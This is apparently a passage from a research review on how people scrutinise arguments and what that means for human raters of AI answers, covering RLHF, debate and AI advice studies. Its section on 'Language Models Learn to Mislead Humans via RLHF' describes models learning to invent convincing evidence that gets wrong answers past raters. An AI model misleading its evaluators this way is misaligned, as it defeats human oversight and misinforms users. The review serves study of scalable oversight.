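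The explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any biased rating. The theory can explain fair ratings of opposing arguments as objective evaluation, and unfair ratings as interference from counterarguments. To test it, researchers need arguments with nothing to object to, or a way to observe the evaluation separately from what follows it.

*Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Trouche, Shao and Mercier, 2019) studied arguments that settle a question for anyone who follows them. One example is showing that a ball costing 10 cents and a bat costing a dollar more would together cost $1.20. Its four experiments varied how confident people were in the answer that the argument challenged and how much they trusted its source. Confidence made no difference to how people evaluated the argument, but trust sometimes did.

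The team then looked at response times and performance on transfer problems, which are new problems that someone who had understood the argument should be able to solve. They concluded that trust affected how many times people considered an argument, rather than directly changing their verdict on it. Suppose a reader has a 40% chance of seeing the point on each reading. An argument read once convinces 40% of readers, and one read twice convinces 1 − 0.6² = 64%. So people can be equally fair to an argument each time they read it and still end up believing the sources they already trusted. Mercier and Sperber's later summary, in which the source didn't seem to matter, leaves out this effect.

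The 2019 article also defends the hypothesis that people may evaluate non-demonstrative arguments objectively too. The data on political arguments offer little support for this, but they don't refute it, since counterarguments may have played a role. The ability to evaluate arguments appears early, at least in simple cases. In one experiment cited in Mercier's review, three-year-olds had to decide which way a dog had gone. They tended to believe a character who had seen the dog rather than one who said that it went that way because it went that way. In another experiment, though, children up to the age of eight had difficulty telling strong arguments for unequal sharing from weak ones. Unlike the question about the dog, that one couldn't be settled by a fact.

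Mercier writes in his 2025 encyclopedia entry that discussion improves a group's performance when members share an incentive to get things right but disagree about the answer. This condition may hold for puzzles but not for political arguments. People solving a syllogism for a small payment have no reason to want one answer more than another, whereas someone reading an argument about abortion may well have a reason to prefer one conclusion.

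### Replications

No other team seems to have published a direct replication of the 2015 experiments, repeating the same procedure on new participants. The second experiment reproduced the main result of the first, but with the same researchers, the same website and one of the same two problems. The original team's 2018 experiments on life expectancy used the same swap but gave people no reasons to judge.

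FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, runs a public atlas that pairs more than 4,400 findings with later attempts to repeat them, searchable at *Has this study been replicated?* FORRT warns that the atlas is incomplete, so a missing entry wouldn't show that nobody had tried. It lists one replication of the finding that belief outweighs quality and records it as successful. That replication is a 2024 study by Deans-Browne and colleagues, so here too the confirmation comes from the original group.

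A useful repeat of the 2015 work would need more people than the original. If the true difference in d′ between writing and judging is the observed 0.81, a team would need roughly 230 non-detectors for a 90% chance of detecting it. That means recruiting about 470 people if they notice as often as people did in 2015. Trouche and colleagues recruited 174 for this comparison and paid them 70 cents each. At that rate, paying 470 people would cost about $330. A third group of similar size, who judged their own arguments presented as those of a stranger who agreed with them, would help separate the effect of authorship from the effect of agreement.

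## What position a rater holds when judging a model's argument, 2022 to 2025

A typical rater of AI answers reads a question together with one or two answers and scores them without first working out their own, unlike the participants in the 2015 experiments. How selective laziness would affect a rater depends on whether the rater already has an answer and which answers the arguments support.

### Four situations

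| The rater's own answer | What the rater reads | What selective laziness predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | One argument | No clear prediction. Nothing the rater believes conflicts with the conclusion, so scrutiny may well be light. |
| Same as the model's | One argument | Light scrutiny. |
| Different from the model's | One argument | Careful scrutiny. |
| Any or none | Two arguments for opposing answers | A rater with an answer checks mainly the argument against it. A rater without one may not check either, but each argument can expose flaws in the other. |

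In the apple problem, a model might answer that none of the fruits are organic, because apples are fruits and none of the apples are organic. A rater who hasn't tried the problem has no particular reason to think of organic pears. A rater who made the same mistake will take the model's argument as confirmation. Only a rater who had picked "some of the fruits are not organic" has a reason to ask where the model went wrong. But if a second model argues for the right answer and mentions that pears could be organic, any of these raters can see the flaw in the first answer without looking for it.

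So the finding gives reason to expect careful scrutiny only when the rater disagrees, and ordinary rating rarely creates disagreement, because raters usually don't answer first and know little about many of the subjects. Instructions to find faults may not make up for the lack of disagreement, since the Finns who rated fallacies were told to be objective and were still lenient towards their own side.

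### One argument and no answer of one's own

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on raters' choices. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes models more convincing without making them more correct.

The main task used stories of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). A model picked one of two answers to a question about a story and argued for it. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw the story, the question, both answers and the model's argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a right answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

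Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the story model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. The table compares people's ratings of the models' output before and after training.

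| Task and source of the reward | Approval | Raters' errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed. In the worst case, raters choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

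The raters seem to have made an effort. They used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540). But a 3,700-word story takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they had to rely on the argument and whatever passages they could find. After training, the models contradicted themselves less often and invented more convincing evidence. Raters who work hard can still miss a bad reason if checking it takes longer than the task allows.

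In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward arguments only for sounding good. Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and room for the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original.

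Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the other story version or the human study, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Their criticism concerns why the models became misleading, and doesn't change the fact that people with the whole story in front of them accepted more wrong answers once the arguments for those answers were better. I think the original study remains good evidence that raters accept polished bad reasons, but is now weak evidence that normal training produces them. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

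### One persuasive model or two debating ones

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of stories but let only the arguing models read them, not the judges. In a format called consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. In debate, two copies of a model argued for opposing answers over three rounds. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Both formats had a limit of 900 words.

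The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 best, who made 953 decisions in the test phase. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories were right 89% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

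Khan and colleagues also made the arguing models more persuasive, for instance by generating 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right one. The judges in this part were language models, so it is less certain that people would respond the same way.

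Debate helps a rater who has no answer and so, because of selective laziness, has little motive to look for objections. The opposing model is instructed to win, so it looks for them instead. The rater still has to recognize a good objection, and the marked quotations probably helped a great deal with that. Khan and colleagues expect that, without them, a model defending the wrong answer could make up a different story.

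In the newest test with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave 507 people each one pair of opposing statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. People picked a statement, read the arguments and picked again. The test used no hidden text or marked quotations. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

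The rise after debate is less impressive than it looks because people started below 50%. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. If all 92 had forgotten their first answer and guessed, they would have averaged 46 right answers and reached 53 or more about one time in eleven. So debate did move people away from their mistakes, but there is only weak evidence that it made them good judges of these questions. Combining people's votes after the debate gave better results, with group accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5%.

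### Judging a model that agrees or disagrees

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, come closest to comparing raters who agree with a model and raters who don't. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim was true, took part in a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

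The researchers assigned the consultant's position at random, so it sometimes matched the participant's first answer and sometimes opposed it. In the table, participants count as accepting the argument if they ended up on the consultant's side. The last two columns show d′ for discrimination and c for strictness, as before, calculated from the published percentages.

| Consultant's position | Accepted when the consultant was right | Accepted when the consultant was wrong | d′ | c |
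|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 89.6% of 135 | 81.1% of 90 | 0.38 | −1.07 |
| Opposite to the participant's | 74.7% of 83 | 50.7% of 140 | 0.65 | −0.34 |

Both differences are in the direction selective laziness predicts. The difference in strictness is about five standard errors, but the difference in discrimination is only about one, even if we treat all sessions as independent. As in the 2015 results, a simple reluctance to change one's answer would also produce the difference in strictness.

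Disagreement also protected people less than the theory might suggest. Half of the participants who started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it. People who disagree may read an argument closely and still lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. Debate protected participants better. Overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

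### A model that is usually right

The consultants in these studies were wrong half the time by design, whereas a good model is usually right, and raters know it. A rater who always accepts such a model's answers will do well without judging any argument. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed those conversations and found that, on factual questions, participants who sent more than one message were right less often. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy stops working when the model can answer every question the rater can.

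For Study 1, the researchers chose questions on subjects that participants were unlikely to know anything about, which were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants got four questions with two possible answers. The researchers arranged the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each participant's four, and told participants that it was right most of the time, but not always.

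Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. Half of them then read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely and gave a new probability. The researchers name GPT-4 when they introduce the study, but GPT-3.5 when they describe the conversations, so the arguments and the conversations may have come from different models.

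Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved less when the model was wrong. In log-odds, a scale on which equal steps are equally strong changes of mind, the average shift was 0.80 when the model was wrong and 1.51 when it was right. Those shifts would take someone who began undecided to about 69% and 82%. So even a wrong answer usually became more believable after a conversation with the model that gave it.

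Reading both arguments made no reliable difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% for people who read them and 69% for the others. But those who read both moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating. Those questions were only a quarter of the total, so a large improvement on them has a small effect on the overall score. If they account for the whole four-point difference, accuracy on them was about 16 points higher.

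In these conversations, participants rarely caught a mistake by judging the model's reasons. The model's own answer was wrong on 192 questions, one per participant, and participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 were slips, outside knowledge, or cases where the participant learned nothing useful. In the other 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong.

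The results in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) are a reason for caution about the benefit of seeing both sides. Participants saw a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so both explanations could be wrong, and participants did not talk with the model.

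### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time in Study 2. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI and gave a final probability. Half the participants also got a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they research.

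Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting GPT-4's answer every time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus for each right answer didn't prevent this.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They think people may have become more confident in the answer whenever they found support for any one of GPT-4's claims. In terms of the table of four situations, these raters started with hardly any view, adopted the model's answer, and then researched it as people who agreed with it. More time to check may not help a rater who has already accepted the answer.

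But the evidence for bias is indirect. The questions were hard, and web searches can mislead people who have seen no answer at all. Ten other people who researched the questions without any AI answer were also right 73% of the time. If seeing GPT-4's answer first had badly biased the research, one might expect these ten to do better on average. Their scores varied more, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, but with only ten people this could be chance. A larger group that did its research before seeing GPT-4's answer would show how much the order matters.

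### Answering before seeing the model's answer

One remedy is to have raters commit to an answer before they see the model's. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarizes the research, forcing functions have reduced people's tendency to follow a machine's advice more reliably than explanations have, at least in single decisions. But three forcing functions did not reduce it among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

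Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to diagnose a written case either before consulting a version of GPT-4 or with its help from the start. The order made little difference overall. Doctors who answered first scored 82% and those who used the model from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the doctors who used it from the start scored 8.9 points higher. The model alone scored at least as high as either group, so deferring to it was a good strategy, and the trial is weak evidence of how well doctors catch errors.

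In the same trial, the researchers told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but its analysis still seemed to follow that answer. A model that sees what the rater thinks may adopt the rater's view, which removes the disagreement that was supposed to prompt careful scrutiny.

Even without this problem, a rater who answers first will disagree with the model only some of the time. Let m be the chance that the model is right and r the chance that the rater is right, and suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the model and rater make mistakes independently. They then disagree with probability m(1 − r) + r(1 − m). For the participants in Study 1, with m = 0.75 and r = 0.55, that is about 0.48. When the model is wrong, the rater would give the same wrong answer 45% of the time and so have no reason to look for the error. Misconceptions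 that people and models share would raise this percentage.

As the model improves, its disagreements with raters become less useful. If the model's accuracy m is 0.95 and the raters are the same, the model is right in 94% of disagreements. Scrutinizing its answers in those cases does more harm than good unless raters are very good at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a rater who is merely strict would mostly reject right answers.

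Raters' judgments are easier to study when raters answer before seeing the AI's advice, because researchers can then tell who initially disagreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes when a person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is right. The person can rightly or wrongly keep the first answer, or rightly or wrongly switch. When the first answer and the advice agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

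### Using people's bias towards their own side

de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, suggest putting the bias to work. They start from the argumentative theory's division of labour between giving reasons and criticizing them. In their proposal, people prepare for a group discussion in three steps. They come up with their own ideas without AI, so that they feel the ideas are theirs and want to defend them. A language model then helps them to express these ideas and find support for them, with a little flattery to keep them invested. Finally, the model raises objections, so that people can prepare for the ones they will meet in the group.

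If the idea applies to rating, a rater who has written down an answer and a reason will want to defend it, and so will look harder for flaws in a model's argument against it. The same bias would also make raters cling to wrong answers, and a rater who works alone has no group to correct them. Having the model flatter raters and strengthen their case would make them cling harder, so a rating procedure should probably leave that step out.

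De Jong and colleagues doubt that models make good opponents. They want the model to help people prepare and leave the real disagreement to the group, because models have nothing at stake and people may defer to them as authorities. A rater who judges a model's argument has the opponent De Jong and colleagues advise against. They did not test their proposal, so its effect on groups is also unknown.

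### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares raters who have committed to an answer with raters who haven't, on the same arguments. The studies of agreement and disagreement also told participants that the arguments came from AI, so they can't show whether people would judge the same words differently if told a person wrote them. One experiment could test both by varying whether raters have committed to an answer and whether the argument is labeled as coming from AI or from a person.

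Researchers would collect problems that have known answers but split people about evenly, and write good and bad arguments for each side. Committed raters would choose an answer and write a reason for it. Uncommitted raters would study the problem for the same length of time without choosing, because committed raters might otherwise do better just from having thought longer. Everyone would then read an argument picked at random from either side and labeled as written by another participant or by an AI model. They would rate how well the reason supports the answer before giving their own final answer.

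If the finding carries over to rating, raters who commit to an answer first should be best at telling strong arguments from weak ones when the argument opposes their answer, and worst when it supports it. For AI training, the most important result is how well uncommitted raters do. If they perform like raters who agree with the argument, ordinary rating lets weak reasons pass. If they perform like raters who disagree, raters don't need to answer first, because not having written the argument is enough. The labels would show whether either pattern changes when people believe a machine is trying to convince them.

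The experiment would be larger than the 2015 ones but not impractical. Researchers would need roughly 1,500 judgments from each of the three kinds of rater (agreeing, disagreeing and uncommitted) to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference in d′ of 0.3 between two of them. If each person judged eight arguments, that would take about 570 people. Detecting an equally large effect of the label on that difference would take about four times as many people. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because these estimates treat a person's eight judgments as independent.

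## Whether people scrutinize AI arguments as they scrutinize other people's

People asked to judge the reasoning in a text are harder on its flaws if they think an AI wrote it than if they think a person did. But when people have to answer a question and an AI offers them an answer, they usually accept it, even if it is wrong. Most of the evidence for both findings dates from 2026, and much of the difference seems to come from the participants' tasks.

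### The same fallacies under five labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people in the United States 32 short comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, an error in reasoning that can make a bad argument convincing. One example was the argument that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants rated how logically accurate the reasoning was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

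The researchers gave four groups a statement about who wrote the comments and told the fifth group nothing about it. All five groups saw comments from the same pool, and people had in fact written all of them with AI help.

| Label | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
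| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

People rated the sound comments about the same under every label, so the AI label didn't just make them stricter. They were better at telling sound comments from flawed ones under that label. The published test statistics imply that single ratings varied by about 1.4 points around the value expected for that rater and comment. Dividing the rating gap between sound and flawed comments by 1.4 gives a rough equivalent of d′, about 0.9 for the AI label and 0.3 for the human one.

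Readers who thought a person had written the comments also spent less time on them. The two groups whose label put a human first took about 25 minutes and the others about 28, or about six seconds more per comment. The faster groups were about as confident in their ratings as the others, so they don't seem to have noticed that they were missing more.

The group without a label judged fallacies as harshly as the groups who thought AI had done most of the work. So people seem to become less critical when they believe the ideas came from a person, rather than more critical when they see an AI label. Participants understood "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, which would explain why that label had a similar effect to the human label. The group without a label may also have been critical because people in online studies now suspect that AI wrote unlabeled comments.

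This result fits poorly with the idea that people scrutinize strangers' arguments by default, since they were least critical of a human stranger. It is more encouraging about raters, who know they are reading a model's answers.

But the participants had an unusual amount of help. They knew from the start that the study was about errors in reasoning, and half of the comments contained one. The researchers had also chosen topics that were unlikely to divide people, so participants had little reason to like or dislike a conclusion. And participants rated only the reasoning, though someone can give an argument a low rating and still come away believing its conclusion.

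### Advice that works without reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) measured whether people adopt an AI's conclusion. British participants read everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice for each side.

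In the first study, 189 people read the advice before answering. Some thought it came from ChatGPT and others thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. They considered the philosopher more reliable, but the label didn't clearly change how much the advice influenced them. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. This is consistent with the results on fallacies, because the label didn't change how people rated sound comments there, and the advice here was sensible enough.

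In the second study, 490 participants gave their own answer and then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants then saw the sensible advice from the first study, presented as AdviceAI's. Those who had tried the useless version trusted AdviceAI less, but its advice influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

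That could mean that people ignore a speaker's record and judge each argument on its merits, much as Mercier and Sperber expect a competent audience to accept a scoundrel's proof. The third study tested this by changing the reasons. Its 663 participants again answered first, and most leaned towards the generous option. AdviceAI then recommended the selfish one in one of three ways:

- With the good reasons from the earlier studies, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education.
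- With no reasons, only a recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma.
- With absurd reasons, for example that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

People who read the bare recommendation moved about 7 points towards it. Those who read good reasons moved about 10 points, judging by the average for the two groups, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Those who read absurd reasons moved about 7 points away from the recommendation, which the researchers had not predicted.

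Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with a recommendation that "seems good enough" and resist it only when something is plainly wrong with it. On this view, people do look at an AI's reasons, but mainly for warning signs. They can tell sense from nonsense, which is much easier than telling a good reason from a weak one.

Another possible explanation is that the good reasons added little that participants hadn't already weighed, since anyone can see from the dilemma that $300 is more than $200. Good reasons might have more effect when they tell the reader something new. The dilemmas also have no right answer, so nobody can say whether the people who changed their answers made a mistake.

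### Taking the chatbot's answer

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles like the bat and ball problem, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

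In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 who had the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those who worked alone (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of its answers were wrong.

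Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no checking. They distinguish it from using a tool for part of a task, such as doing a sum on a calculator.

The 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of themselves, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. If the people who consulted it were about as good at the puzzles as everyone else, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on roughly a quarter (80% minus 54%) of the puzzles where they asked and it was wrong. In the other cases, it gave an explanation for something the participant was already inclined to believe, and selective laziness predicts that people scrutinize such explanations lightly. Shaw and Nave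 didn't record an answer before the consultation, so their data can't show who agreed with the chatbot from the start.

The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it, with d′ and c calculated from those percentages as before.

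| Participants | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right answers slightly more often, so they mostly became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers always combined payment with feedback, and feedback may have mattered more, because it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes.

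The chatbot's errors still lowered accuracy considerably. With payment and feedback, people got 64.2% right on the one puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot, but only 45.5% when it was set to give wrong answers. That is a loss of about 19 points, compared with 12 points for the unpaid group (from 42.4% to 30.7%). Payment and feedback improved people's own thinking more than their checking of the chatbot.

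The d′ of 0.62 in the first experiment is close to the 0.63 and 0.68 of the two 2015 experiments, in which people judged their own arguments presented as a stranger's. People were stricter in 2015, when c was slightly above zero. This may be partly because doing nothing in 2015 counted as rejecting the argument, whereas someone who has consulted a chatbot can copy its answer without effort.

### An answer in place of "I don't know"

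People can also decline to answer a hard question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to see whether AI makes this less likely. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would nearly always get them wrong.

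In one experiment, people without AI left 44% of the questions unanswered or said they didn't know, while people who could ask the model did so for 3%. In the experiments without payment, the model's help cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have missed questions they would have got right alone. Where the researchers measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

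Putting money at stake helped a little. In the third study, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Declining had no effect on their earnings, and they were reminded of these rules before every question. People without AI declined 41% of the questions, and people with AI declined 8%. At those rates, a person without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and a person with AI about 36 cents. Results were similar when the model's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. People with AI then declined 1% of the questions, or 7% when money was at stake.

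Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no easy way to know that. People who usually get good answers from a chatbot have reason to expect a good answer about a film, and the newer models the researchers tried often answered the less obscure questions correctly. The researchers had also told the model to answer briefly, so participants had hardly any reasoning to examine. The experiments show how readily people give up their doubts when given an answer, but little about how they treat an AI's arguments.

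### Explanations for false verdicts

An older experiment compared AI verdicts with and without explanations. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). About half of the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict of true or false and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation generated by GPT-3, a model that is now several generations old. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

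A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, so most of the change came from the verdict alone. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may have been more novel or stirred more emotion.

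The researchers also checked whether each explanation, if true, would establish the verdict. When it wouldn't, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less than when it would. For true headlines, the effect of a bad inference was about as large but could have been chance. This is some evidence that people notice when a reason doesn't support its conclusion, even when the reason comes from a machine and they are reading quickly. Noticing bad inferences doesn't help them when the inference is fine but the facts are invented. One deceptive explanation cited a bus tour by Planned Parenthood to support a false headline about the organization, and a reader who doesn't know whether the tour took place can't find the fault by reading carefully.

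The trivia half of the experiment deserves less weight because the article's example of a deceptive explanation is true. The example is that an aircraft's black box is painted bright orange to make it easier to find after a crash.

### What the participants had to do

| Study | Own answer first? | What the AI offered | The participant's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | No | An argument | Rate the reasoning |
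| Landes and colleagues, third study | Yes | A recommendation with good, absurd or no reasons | Answer again |
| Shaw and Nave | No | An answer and a short explanation, on request | Solve the problem |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No | A brief answer | Answer or decline |
| Danry and colleagues | Yes | A verdict, with or without an explanation | Rate the statement again |

Committing to an answer doesn't seem to be enough to make people critical, because participants who answered first still didn't resist the AI much. Danry's participants moved a long way, even though the scale for their second rating started at their first rating. Landes's participants moved less, but a bare recommendation was enough to move them. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the same material without answering first, so people might have moved further if they hadn't answered first.

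Participants also committed to their answer only slightly, by moving a slider. This took a second and gave them no argument to defend, whereas the participants in 2015 had written out a reason for their answer. People may look for flaws in an opposing argument only once they have an argument of their own.

The task seems to matter more. The clearest evidence of scrutiny comes from the study in which people had to rate the reasoning and had no use for the conclusion. In the other studies, people had to give an answer and the AI had already given one, so checking its reasoning was an extra step they could skip without visible consequences. When payment and feedback made the consequences visible, people checked more.

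Raters of AI answers fall between these situations. Like participants in the study of fallacies, they judge a text and don't have to use it. But developers often ask only which of two answers is better, and a rater can decide that by picking the one whose conclusion sounds right. If the difference comes from the task, asking raters to mark the reasoning separately should make them more careful, even without creating disagreement first. These studies can't confirm that, because they also differ in subject, materials and whether participants knew that some of the arguments were bad. An experiment could check it by collecting both a rating of the reason and a final answer from the same people, as proposed earlier for committed and uncommitted raters.

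### When the AI's words count as one's own

People who write with a chatbot may later forget which parts it wrote, and they would then have no reason to treat those parts as someone else's.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people for ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for one sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say whether each idea and its wording had come from them or from the AI.

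When the idea and the sentence were both their own, people identified the source of the idea correctly 92.4% of the time. When both came from the AI, they were right 79.3% of the time. When the AI supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence, they were right only 37.7% of the time. That is below the 50% that guessing would give, so they were systematically claiming the AI's ideas as their own. They had contributed little to those ideas. In the AI rounds, they could prompt the chatbot and choose what to copy, but the program only let them paste in its text or delete parts of it.

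Their mistake is understandable, because the test showed them the sentence they had written, not the original idea. They probably recognized their own writing and assumed the idea was theirs too. Their average confidence was still 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when all the work was their own.

Zindulka and colleagues didn't test whether people judged ideas more leniently after claiming them as their own. In the SPOT experiments, telling people that a theory was theirs produced only a small preference for it. But people who remember a chatbot's argument as their own may also lose a chance to object, because they have already accepted the argument and no longer wonder whether the chatbot is wrong.

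*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 by a team from Cornell and other universities, comes closer to showing an effect on opinions. Across two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while an AI assistant suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side, and in a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. According to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for felons, and it moved people in both directions.

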